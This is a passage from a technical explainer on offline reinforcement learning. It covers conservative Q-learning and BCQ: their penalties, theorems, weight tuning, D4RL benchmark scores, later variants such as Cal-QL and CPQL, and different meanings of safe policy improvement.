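One could fix a policy, set μ equal to it, train the critic to convergence, improve the policy and start again. That is expensive, so Kumar and colleagues let μ follow the current critic. In each state, they take the μ that maximises

E[Q(s, a)] with a from μ + the entropy of μ.

The entropy measures how evenly μ spreads its choices, and including it keeps μ from putting all its weight on one action. The solution is a softmax, in which μ(a | s) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). Substituting it into the loss gives the standard version of the method, CQL(H):

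α E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))² ].

The log-sum-exp term behaves like a smooth maximum. If three actions have values of 5, 1 and 0, it equals about 5.02. Its slope with respect to each value is that action's softmax probability, so about 98% of the downward pressure falls on the action valued at 5. Levine and colleagues write that the penalty tends to minimise whichever Q-value is largest. This suits offline learning, since the largest value enters the next target and is also the most likely to be an overestimate.

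*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the penalty as T log E[exp(Q/T)], where T is a temperature and the expectation is over actions drawn from a proposal distribution. The penalty is close to the maximum Q-value of the proposed actions when T is small, and close to their average Q-value when T is large. The paper describes this soft-max form as better controlled in practice than a plain average, which penalizes every sampled action equally.

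For a few discrete actions, a program can compute the sum exactly. For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes as intractable, so implementations estimate it from samples. In each state, Kumar and colleagues draw N = 10 actions uniformly at random and another 10 from the current policy π, and compute

log [ (1/2N) Σᵢ exp Q(s, aᵢ) / u(aᵢ) + (1/2N) Σⱼ exp Q(s, aⱼ) / π(aⱼ | s) ],

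where i runs over the uniform draws, j runs over the policy's draws and u is the uniform density. Dividing by the density corrects for the fact that some actions are likelier to be drawn than others. The policy's draws matter because a handful of random actions would often miss the region that the critic overrates.

Twenty samples are few when actions have many components, and the weights can make the estimate erratic. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried CQL(ρ) for tasks such as controlling a robotic hand with 24 joints. CQL(ρ) draws actions from the previous policy and weights them by exp Q, without dividing by a density. It trained more stably on the hand but did worse than CQL(H) on three simpler locomotion tasks. Another variant, CQL(var), penalises the variance of the Q-values across actions.

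### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.1 covers the loss without the push-up term. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy π, and let n be the number of times the dataset contains a given pair. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Q̂ ≤ Q − α (I − γP)⁻¹ [ μ / π_β ] + (I − γP)⁻¹ [ C R / ((1 − γ) √n) ],

where Q is the true value under π, R is the largest possible reward and C is a constant that depends on δ and on how random the environment is. The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ adds up a quantity over all future steps with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 at every step accumulates to 10. The last term is the most that sampling error can add. If μ gives every action some probability, a large enough α outweighs the sampling error, and the estimate for *every* action in the dataset's states is then a lower bound.

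Theorem 3.2 covers the full loss with μ equal to π. Writing V for the policy's value in a state, and letting n now count the visits to each state,

V̂ ≤ V − α (I − γP)⁻¹ [ D ] + (I − γP)⁻¹ [ C R / ((1 − γ) √n) ],

where P now links states, and

D(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ) = Σₐ (π(a | s) − π_β(a | s))² / π_β(a | s).

The second form shows that D is never negative, and is zero only when the policy matches the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies D as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the two-action example, D is 1.78, and multiplying it by α gives the drop of 0.18. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this guarantee applies to the average value over the policy's actions, not to each action's value, and this is also true in the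 two-action example.

The α that Theorem 3.2 requires is proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data allows an α ten times smaller. It is also proportional to 1/D. The penalty disappears as the policy approaches the behaviour policy, and no finite α makes up for the remaining sampling error.

The push-up term has to weight actions by how often they appear in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that with any other weighting, the critic could overestimate the value of at least one policy.

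Theorem 3.3 deals with the difference between the softmax μ of CQL(H) and the policy that the actor has actually learned. Let ε be a limit on the total variation distance between the two, meaning that no set of actions differs in probability by more than ε. The estimate of the learned policy's value is still a lower bound if

D(s) ≥ ε × the largest ratio of the softmax probability to π_β(a | s),

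with D computed for the softmax policy. If the softmax chose evenly in the two-action example, the left side would be 1.78 and the largest ratio would be 5, so ε could be as large as 0.36. The policy therefore has to change slowly enough to stay near the softmax of the latest critic. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues accordingly set the policy's learning rate at 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's.

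According to Theorem 3.4, if α is large enough, CQL's penalty increases the amount by which the average value of recorded actions exceeds the average value of actions from μ. In the two-action example, this gap grows from 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 to 0.98 − 0.72 = 0.26. The recorded actions can therefore still have higher values even if a network's errors raise the value of an unseen action somewhat.

Theorem 3.5 restates the method as a penalty on the policy. Choosing the policy with the highest CQL value is equivalent to maximising

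J(π) − α/(1 − γ) × the average of D(s) over the states that π visits,

where J is the expected return. Both parts refer to the imaginary decision process built from the data. From this form, Kumar and colleagues go on to limit how far the policy can fall below the behaviour policy.

The divergence D makes CQL a density constraint in the sense used for BCQ and BEAR, because it grows whenever the policy takes an action more often than it occurs in the data, even if the data contain that action thousands of times. In the invented network log, 3% of decisions are aggressive and earn 21 instead of 16. If each decision is a separate one-step problem, the policy given by Theorem 3.5 takes the aggressive action with probability 0.03 + 0.073/α. This is about 10% when α = 1 and reaches 100% only when α falls to 0.075.

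*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (2022) argues that some α gives the right balance in a single state, but that one α may not suit every state. Where the behaviour policy nearly always took the same action, a strong penalty can keep the learned policy on a good action. Where the behaviour policy varied widely, the same penalty can keep the learned policy from settling on the best of the recorded actions. The paper proposes CQL (ReDS), which varies the strength of the constraint from state to state.

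### Missing actions and neural networks

The CQL update divides by π_β(a | s), so Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has nonzero probability in the data at every recorded state. If an action is absent, its table entry appears only in the term that pushes values down. That term has a constant slope of αμ(a | s), so the loss has no minimum and training lowers the entry indefinitely. Under log-sum-exp, the slope shrinks as the value falls, so the entry falls more slowly but never stops falling. Kumar and colleagues note that one can clip values to the range ±2R/(1 − γ).

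When Q-values are stored in a table, giving a very low value to an action missing from the data does no harm. With a neural network and continuous actions, almost every action is missing from the data, and lowering the value of one sampled action also changes the values of similar actions, including ones in the data. How far the penalty spreads depends on how the network generalises, which the tabular theorems do not cover.

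Kumar and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 in two directions. For critics that are linear in fixed features, the lower bound holds on average over the dataset's states if α is also large enough to offset the error from features that cannot represent the true values. For neural networks, they treat each round as a single small gradient step and assume that the network responds to it almost linearly, an approximation suited to extremely wide networks. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

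In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) gave the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond the tabular case. They assume that a known set of candidate functions contains the true optimal Q-values, and that a second set contains the exact target of every candidate. The data must cover the best policy's choices but not every action. They also subtract from the reward a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the weight on the Bellman error is well chosen, the shortfall from the best policy then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps.

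The KL penalty matters to this result because the bound grows without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero. The other assumptions are not enough without it. Liu, Snyder and Wei construct a family of problems with only four candidate functions, one of them correct, and data that cover the best policy well. The learner may still need a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of states, unless the best action is clearly better than the second best.

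Their guarantee also differs from Theorem 3.2. It limits how far CQL's estimate at the starting state can exceed the value of the *best* policy, whereas Theorem 3.2 compares the estimate with the value of the policy being evaluated. A critic could satisfy the new limit and still overestimate the value of a mediocre policy. The theory therefore doesn't establish that a deep CQL critic underestimates the value of its own policy, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

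### Setting the weight

With α = 0, CQL is the same as the algorithm it builds on. As α grows, the policy moves towards the behaviour policy. The update subtracts α times a ratio from a Q-value, so α has the units of reward. A setting that works for one task may therefore be ten times too small for a task with rewards ten times larger.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical implementations either fix α, often between 1 and 10, or adjust it during training. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues set α to 1.0 when training on 10% of the available records and to 4.0 when training on 1%. This is consistent with the theory, in which scarcer data require a larger α.

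For continuous control they made α a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable price on exceeding a limit. The designer sets a budget b for the difference between the log-sum-exp and the average value of recorded actions. The first part of the loss becomes

α ( E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] − b ),

and while the critic minimises the loss, α changes so as to increase it. When the difference exceeds b, α rises and the penalty becomes stronger. When the difference is below b, α falls towards zero.

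This replaces the choice of α with the choice of b, which can also be chosen badly. With b = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and Q-values fell to about −1,000,000. With b = 10, Q-values on some datasets of human demonstrations rose above 1,000,000. Kumar and colleagues settled on 5 for the human demonstrations and 10 for simulated locomotion. They chose both by looking at predicted values on the dataset, without running the policy, so the procedure requires only recorded data.

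Adjusting α automatically worked better than fixing it at 5 in all eight of their comparisons. On one task, in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a medium-sized maze, it raised the success rate from 21% to 53%. Yet *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), which used camera images and a separate implementation, found that a fixed α worked best.

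A large α can bias CQL's value estimates even where the data cover the policy's actions well. Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured CQL's errors for a fixed policy at the starting state of a pendulum task. In one case, the behaviour policy chose torques uniformly between −2 and 2, while the evaluated policy stayed close to 0. The data covered all the evaluated policy's actions, so no penalty was necessary. CQL still gave a substantial negative bias to torques near 0 and a positive bias to the others, and both grew with α. Setting α to zero would remove the bias, but it would fail in another case, where the behaviour policy favoured torques near −1 and 1 and rarely chose any near 0. Yeom and colleagues instead multiply the penalty by a factor that falls below 1 where the policy's actions are common enough in the data.

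CQL can also resemble one-step reinforcement learning, depending on α. One-step methods estimate the behaviour policy's values and improve on that policy only once. *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) predicts that, for a related actor-critic method, a penalty on the critic comes closest to one-step learning when its weight is 1.

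### Predicted and actual returns

Kumar and colleagues tested the lower bound on three Hopper datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline benchmarks. They averaged the critic's prediction of the policy's value over the states in each dataset and subtracted the discounted return the policy earned. A negative difference means the critic underestimated the policy's value.

| Data | CQL(H) | CQL without the push-up term | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
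|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | +885,000 | +4 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Partly trained and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 | +66 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated the actual return on all three datasets, and every other method overestimated it. The full version's estimates were much closer than those of the version without the push-up term, as Theorem 3.2 predicts. Taking the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics, a common precaution against overestimation, still produced large overestimates, with an error of about 26 trillion on the first dataset when using two critics.

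This is encouraging evidence that the bound can hold for deep networks, but it comes from one simulated robot, and the critic can overestimate some states even if the average is below the true value. Whether the bound holds also depends on the weight, since values rose above a million on the human demonstrations when the budget was wrong. Practitioners therefore can't assume that a CQL critic gives a lower bound.

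### Changed values or restricted choices

In the looping state described earlier, BCQ excludes the overrated absent action from the maximum but leaves its value 0.5 above the recorded action's. CQL(H) adds a penalty of α log(1 + exp(d)), where d is this gap, and the penalty falls as d falls. If the network can change d separately from the recorded action's value q, training lowers d until the absent action ranks below the recorded one. The maximum then selects the recorded action, and q shrinks towards 0, as it does under BCQ.

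Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks. They compared the highest value among randomly drawn actions with the value of the recorded action, using Hopper data from an expert and from a partly trained policy. The recorded action generally had the higher value under CQL, while the highest-valued random action generally exceeded it under BEAR, which restricts the policy as BCQ does. On the expert data, this gap under BEAR kept growing, and the policy's performance eventually collapsed. Restricting the policy kept unfamiliar actions out of the targets, but the network still generalised wrongly to them.

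Unlike BCQ, CQL also needs no generative model of the behaviour policy, because it draws recorded actions directly from the dataset. Since its penalty acts on estimates, a designer can reverse the penalty's sign to raise predictions of cost.

The two methods also treat rare actions differently. In the two-action example, the second action is 0.11 times as common as the first, so discrete BCQ with its default threshold of 0.3 never chooses it. With the same μ and α as before, CQL would choose it if its true value exceeded the first action's by more than about 0.44. This margin is the same whether the rare action has ten records or 100,000, because the penalty depends on the action's share of the data. Kumar and colleagues sketch a variant that divides the penalty by the number of records, so the penalty shrinks as the data grows.

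A penalty based on each action's share of the records helps when one action is rare and another is common. In the earlier example, the standard treatment succeeded in 50 of 100 cases and the rival succeeded in its only trial, and BCQL picked the rival. With an even μ and α = 0.1, CQL lowers the rival's estimate from 1 to −3.95, raises the standard treatment's from 0.5 to 0.55, and picks the standard treatment. But if the records held only one failure of the standard treatment and one success of the rival, the shares would be equal and the penalty would be zero. CQL would then pick the rival because of a single success, just as BCQL does.

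Neither method trains on states outside the dataset. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that CQL overestimates values in slightly disturbed states, which a policy can easily enter when deployed. Their variant adds small random noise to the recorded states. A second model estimates which actions would lead from the disturbed state to the recorded next state, and training raises the values of those actions.

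## How well do the two methods perform, and where do they fall short?

Most published scores for BCQ and CQL come from D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets released by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). Each dataset comes with a simulator, so researchers can train a policy offline and then measure how it performs. The team chose simulators because estimates from recorded data alone were not yet reliable enough to compare policies.

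### Tasks and scores

The locomotion tasks use the simulated robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data include everything collected while training a policy to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns a reward of 1 only when it reaches a goal. The datasets contain journeys between various points in the maze, so a policy has to join parts of different journeys. In Adroit, a 24-joint hand has to twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball. The "human" datasets for these tasks hold only 25 demonstrations each. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several household actions in one episode, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle.

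Returns differ greatly between tasks, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, though a policy can score above or below that range. On Hopper, where the expert's return is 3,234, a return of 1,752 gives a score of 54.5. In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal.

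Fu and colleagues note that D4RL does not include highly random environments, such as healthcare and financial markets. Good D4RL scores are therefore weak evidence about the problem of lucky outcomes, which affects both methods.

### The results of 2020

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behaviour cloning, BEAR, ordinary soft actor-critic, and two versions of BRAC, which also keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. CQL roughly matched the best of the other methods on locomotion data from a single policy, but did much better on data from a mixture of policies. On combined random and expert data, it scored 92.5 on HalfCheetah, 91.1 on Walker2d and 110.5 on Hopper, while the best scores among the other methods were 53.0, 2.7 and 11.1.

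In the medium-sized maze, CQL reached the goal in 61.2% of attempts with one dataset and 53.7% with another. In the large maze, it reached the goal in about 15% of attempts. Of the methods compared with it, only BEAR reached the goal in these mazes, in 8% of attempts with one dataset.

CQL also performed well on Atari games when data were scarce. Using 1% of the records from an online agent's training, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert and 61 on Breakout, compared with 384 and 11 for the better of two deep Q-learning variants. With 10% of the records, CQL won on three of the five games and lost on Seaquest and Asterix.

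Kumar and colleagues also report scores two to nine times those of the next best offline method on Adroit, but some of these ratios are between very low scores. Trained on human demonstrations, standard CQL scored 4.4 at hammering, 9.9 at opening a door and 0.2 at moving a ball, so it hardly learned these tasks.

Cloning sometimes matched or beat CQL. It scored 107.0 to CQL's 104.8 on the expert data for HalfCheetah, and 56.9 to the better CQL variant's 40.3 on the "cloned" pen data, which mix demonstrations with an imitator's attempts. On Hopper's medium-expert data, cloning scored 111.9, but the papers disagree about CQL. Kumar and colleagues list CQL at 111.0 on Hopper and 98.7 on Walker2d, while Fu and colleagues swap the two scores. Cloning therefore either tied with CQL on Hopper or beat it by 13 points. Scores for competing methods are uncertain too, since one paper gives BEAR 4.0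 on this Hopper dataset and the other gives it 96.3.

Kumar and colleagues did not include BCQ in these tests, but Fu and colleagues ran it with mostly default settings:

| Dataset | Cloning | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.8 | 33.1 | 48.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| AntMaze, medium maze ("play" data) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze ("play" data) | 0.0 | 6.7 | 15.8 |
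| Pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 68.9 | 37.5 |
| Moving a ball, expert data | 101.3 | 41.6 | 95.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 47.5 | 8.1 | 51.0 |

CQL outscored BCQ on at least 10 of the 12 locomotion datasets and scored far higher on the medium maze and kitchen tasks. But BCQ scored almost twice as much as CQL on the pen task with human demonstrations. This result contradicts Kumar and colleagues' claim that CQL was the only method to beat behavioral cloning on such data.

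### Two simpler rivals

In 2021, two simpler methods appeared that many later studies build on. Fujimoto and Gu proposed TD3+BC, which leaves the critic's training unchanged and adds an imitation term to the actor's. TD3 is a version of DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. The actor learns to maximise

w Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where a is the recorded action. The weight w is usually 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so that multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the balance between the two terms. TD3+BC needs neither a generative model nor a sum over sampled actions.

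Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, avoids evaluating unrecorded actions during training. It trains a second network V(s) to estimate the value of a state from its recorded actions alone, by minimising the average of

|τ − 1[Q(s, a) < V(s)]| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where the bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best one. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, for example, V equals τ.

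The critic's target is r + γV(s′), so it doesn't include a maximum over unfamiliar actions. IQL then clones the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). With β = 3, an action worth one unit more than another gets about 20 times the weight.

Rare good actions remain difficult for IQL. In the invented network log, where 3% of decisions earn 21 and the rest earn 16, τ = 0.9 gives V = 17.1 if each decision is a separate one-step problem. This value is above the average of 16.15 but well below 21.

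### What independent reruns found

*CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) reimplements these methods and tests them on D4RL, using a later version of the locomotion and AntMaze data. It reports the final policy's score, averaged over four training runs. The table also includes a version of cloning that copies only the 10% of recorded episodes with the highest returns, and Maze2D, in which the agent moves a ball through a maze.

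| Tasks | Cloning | Cloning, best 10% | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 50.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Maze2D (3) | 1.1 | 12.6 | 62.0 | 33.7 | 46.2 |
| AntMaze (6) | 17.2 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 50.7 | 57.2 |
| Adroit (12) | 48.2 | 42.7 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 53.4 |
| All 30 | 38.0 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 61.9 |

CQL did no better than plain cloning overall because it failed almost completely on Adroit, which makes up 12 of the 30 tasks. Without Adroit, CQL averages about 62 and cloning about 31. On each of the four Adroit expert datasets, cloning scored above 100 and CQL scored about 0. Fu and colleagues had reported CQL scores between 87 and 107 on the same four tasks.

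A gap that large suggests a problem with settings or code more than a limit of the method. Tarasov and colleagues found that settings from an implementation in one programming framework sometimes worked badly in another, as with CQL on Adroit. They conclude that CQL is extremely sensitive to its settings and implementation details. AntMaze required critics with five hidden layers, but that depth lowered scores on other tasks.

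The tie between CQL and cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data also disappeared in the rerun, where CQL scored 99.3 and cloning scored 52.3. But cloning only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns was enough to beat CQL, with a score of 111.2.

ReBRAC, a development of TD3+BC, performed best overall, with an average of 76.0. Tarasov also led the work on ReBRAC, so this test is not fully independent.

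### Tuning by trial

A policy's performance can vary greatly during training, and an offline learner cannot directly measure it. In the smallest Maze2D task, CQL's best policy during training scored 92.1 and its last one scored −8.9. Across all 30 tasks, taking the best policy instead of the last raised CQL's average from 37.6 to 55.8. Finding the best policy requires running many candidates in the simulator.

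The same applies to choosing α, the learning rate or the size of the network. A hospital, for example, could not try forty versions of a dosing policy on patients and keep the best. Fu and colleagues warn that tuning in the simulator overstates how well a method would perform where such trials are impossible. They recommend tuning on one group of tasks and measuring performance on another without further changes.

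### Human demonstrations

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on data that people had recorded by steering simulated robot arms. For each task, one skilled operator gave 200 demonstrations and six operators of varying skill gave another 300. Two easier tasks also had data from agents trained by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

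The researchers saved policies throughout training, tested each in 50 simulated attempts and reported the best success rate. For policies that received exact object positions, this meant 2,000 attempts per training run. The table gives results for placing a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. "Cloning with memory" uses a network that also receives earlier observations.

| Data | Task | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
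|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | Can | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| One skilled operator | Can | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| One skilled operator | Square nut | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Six operators | Can | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Six operators | Square nut | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |

BCQ beat cloning on the agents' data but lost to it on all the human data except the easiest task, lifting a cube. CQL did even worse. Unlike the agents, people base their choices on what they did earlier as well as on the current observation, which may be why memory helped cloning so much.

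Cloning outperformed BCQ and CQL even on data containing both good and bad decisions, where value estimates should help most. One operator produced the data by placing the can correctly from 100 starting positions, then throwing it outside the bin from the same positions. A method that uses rewards should learn to prefer the successful actions, while cloning cannot distinguish them from the failures. Cloning succeeded in 64.0% of attempts, BCQ in 44.7% and CQL in 6.0%.

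A bad policy can result from poor value estimates or from a poor way of turning them into actions. Comparing BCQ with behavioral cloning partly tests which is the cause, because BCQ differs in having a critic. Mandlekar and colleagues gave BCQ's action model the same design and settings as their cloned policy. On the can task with the skilled operator's data, the cloned policy succeeded in 95.3% of attempts and this version of BCQ in 32.0%. Choosing among the proposed actions by estimated value was therefore much worse than picking one at random.

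Mandlekar and colleagues attribute the poor results to the critic. The action model may also contribute, as BCQ's autoencoder did in tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues. Small adjustments to the proposed actions did even more harm. Turning on BCQ's perturbation network, which makes these adjustments, cut its success rate on the can task from 88.7% to 8.0%.

Settings mattered for CQL here as well. Trained on the skilled operator's data, it lifted a cube in 92.7% of attempts, but in only 21.3% after the researchers divided its learning rates by ten. On the agents' data, fixing α instead of adjusting it during training cut success from 64.0% to 8.0%. More tuning might therefore raise CQL's scores, although the researchers had already chosen its best policy by trial.

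### When the penalty is too strong

CQL can also fail because its penalty can undervalue good actions. The penalty lowers the estimated value of an action that is rarer in the data than under μ, the distribution of actions that CQL penalizes, even if the action's recorded outcomes were good.

Take a state with three actions, each of which ends the episode. Doctors in the data choose a standard treatment 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each. With α = 0.1, the CQL update gives these estimates:

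| Action | Share of data | True value | Estimate, even μ | Estimate, CQL(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Rare and good | 5% | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Rare and bad | 5% | 0.00 | −0.57 | −0.18 |

Both versions rank the best treatment below the standard one. With a uniform μ, the estimates for the good and bad rare treatments each fall by 0.57. The standard version, CQL(H), lowers the good treatment's estimate more, by 0.67, and the bad one's by only 0.18, because its μ gives more weight to actions with high estimates.

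With a uniform μ, lowering α to 0.05 would rank the good treatment first, at 1.22 against 1.03. But the penalty may then be too weak in other states, so several modifications are meant to reduce the penalty only where it is unnecessary, or to make a small penalty sufficient.

### Conservative Peng's Q(λ)

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep CQL's penalty but change the target. Ordinary CQL's target contains only one recorded reward. Conservative Peng's Q(λ), or CPQL, also uses the rewards that followed in the record. It works backwards through a short recorded sequence, computing

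Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ [ (1 − λ) Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λ Gᵢ₊₁ ].

λ sets the weight given to the recorded continuation. When λ = 0, the target is the same as CQL's, and as λ approaches 1, the target depends more on what the behaviour policy did. Kim and Oh used sequences of five steps in their experiments.

The looping state, where the recorded action's value rose to 4.5 instead of 0, shows why this reduces overestimation. With λ = 0.5 and a long recorded sequence, only half of the gap between the two actions' estimates enters each target, so the value stops at 2.25 even without a penalty. A smaller α can then correct the remaining overestimation.

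The drawback is that the critic no longer estimates the value of the learned policy π. Without the penalty, the critic's values converge to those of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ and π otherwise. Kim and Oh prove that, for a large enough α, CPQL's estimate is a lower bound on the mixture's value. They also prove that, ignoring sampling error, the best such mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. Neither result directly covers π alone, the actor that the algorithm trains.

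Their bound on the shortfall from the best policy includes the term

2λR / (1 − γ)² × the average distance between the best policy and the behaviour policy,

where R is the largest possible reward. A large λ is therefore cheap when the data come from a good policy and expensive when they come from a bad one. Kim and Oh accept that using several steps may hurt performance on low-quality data, where λ can be set to 0.

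On Walker2d, CPQL's scores changed less with α than CQL's and stayed high when α was small. Over 15 locomotion datasets, CPQL averaged 83, against 67 for CQL, 68 for TD3+BC and 69 for IQL. The method of Yeom and colleagues, which weakens the penalty where the data are sufficient, averaged 80. On AntMaze, CPQL averaged 66, IQL 63 and CQL 51. Kim and Oh reran CQL only on the locomotion data and used its 2020 scores elsewhere, so the AntMaze comparison is less direct. CQL clearly outscored CPQL on one of the six AntMaze datasets, by 84.0 to 68.6. The comparison did not include BCQ.

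### Calibrated values for later online training

Values that are too low cause a different problem when training continues online. Suppose the policy's usual actions are worth 20, but the critic values them at −50. The agent tries a worse action, worth 5, and the critic soon learns a value close to 5 for it. The policy then switches to the worse action, and performance falls until the critic corrects its estimates for the usual actions.

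Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a floor under CQL's penalty. The penalty becomes

α ( E[ max(Q(s, a), V_β(s)) ] with a from the policy − E[ Q(s, a) ] with a from the data ),

where V_β(s) is the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy, estimated from recorded returns. Once an action's estimate falls below V_β(s), the first term stops pushing it down.

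This corrects the scale of the values but not necessarily their order. In the example with three treatments and an even μ, the good rare treatment's value would settle at V_β, which is 0.975, instead of 0.93. That is still below the standard treatment's 1.06.

The evidence for a benefit is mixed. Tarasov and colleagues trained each method offline for a million steps and then online for another million. On AntMaze, CQL's average score rose from 48.4 to 95.6 and Cal-QL's from 53.0 to 97.3. Cal-QL also failed less often during training, in 7% of attempts on average compared with 11% for CQL. Neither method learned the four Adroit tasks in this test, even with online data, while IQL's average on those tasks rose from 21.7 to 45.0.

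Kim and Oh found a clearer difference in shorter runs of 250,000 offline and 300,000 online steps. Policies that started from CQL lost performance when online training began, and a larger α made the drop worse. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly than CPQL, which either avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly.

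## Does conservatism alone make a policy safe?

Researchers in offline learning use "safe" in at least three senses. It can mean that a policy earns no less reward than the behaviour policy, that it stays in situations the data cover, or that it keeps a stated cost, such as the number of overdoses, under a limit. BCQ and CQL can help with reward and coverage, but neither accounts for a separate cost.

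Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients survive and 5% suffer a severe side effect. A learned policy always gives the stronger of two common treatments, which raises survival to 82% and side effects to 20%. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, this policy outperforms the doctors and uses only treatments that are common in the data, but it would break a 10% limit on side effects.

### No worse than the behaviour policy

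Safe policy improvement is a guarantee about reward. With probability at least 1 − δ,

return of the new policy ≥ return of the behaviour policy − ζ,

where ζ is the permitted shortfall. Kumar and colleagues prove such a guarantee for CQL in their Theorem 3.6, with

ζ = 2 [ C₁/(1 − γ) + γRC₂/(1 − γ)² ] × E[ √(|A|/n(s)) × √(D(s) + 1) ] − [ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_β) ].

The first part is the largest loss that sampling error can cause. C₁ and C₂ are constants for the errors in estimated rewards and transition probabilities, R is the largest possible reward, |A| is the number of actions and n(s) is the number of records in state s. The average is over the states the new policy visits. D(s) is the divergence that CQL penalises, and it affects the sampling error because rare actions have the fewest records.

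The second part is the new policy's improvement over the behaviour policy in Ĵ, the return in the decision process built from the data. Because CQL subtracts its penalty from Ĵ and the behaviour policy's penalty is zero, this improvement must be at least as large as the new policy's penalty. If the improvement exceeds the sampling error, ζ is negative and, with high probability, the new policy is truly better.

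The sampling term can be very large in practice. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, four actions, 10,000 records in every state and both constants equal to 1, it is at least 400, although the returns of two policies can differ by at most 200. Reducing the term to 1 would take at least 1.6 billion records per state. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it could not certify a policy in such a case.

Kumar and colleagues compare their result with earlier theorems by Laroche and colleagues for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). Those theorems depend on the horizon and the number of records in a similar way, but SPIBB works differently from CQL. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) describes SPIBB's rule, in which the designer sets a threshold for the number of records. For any state-action pair with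 no more records than the threshold, the new policy must copy the behaviour policy's probability. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

Suppose doctors give one treatment to 60% of similar patients, a second to 30% and a third to 10%, and the third has too few records to evaluate reliably. SPIBB keeps giving the third treatment to 10% of patients and gives the better of the other two to the remaining 90%. If the third treatment is dangerous, 10% of patients still receive it, even if the few records all show harm. Galesloot and colleagues point out that SPIBB assumes the behaviour policy is already safe. Its guarantee limits how much worse the new policy can be than the old one, so it is of little use if the old one was dangerous.

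### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism itself produces safe behaviour. They used offline methods to train policies on data with false rewards and found that the policies often performed well anyway.

In the simplest example, an agent has to reach a key on a five-by-five grid without touching lava. The reward is 1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for every other move. The data contain 100 copies of an optimal episode and 400 copies of one in which the agent touches lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20-step limit.

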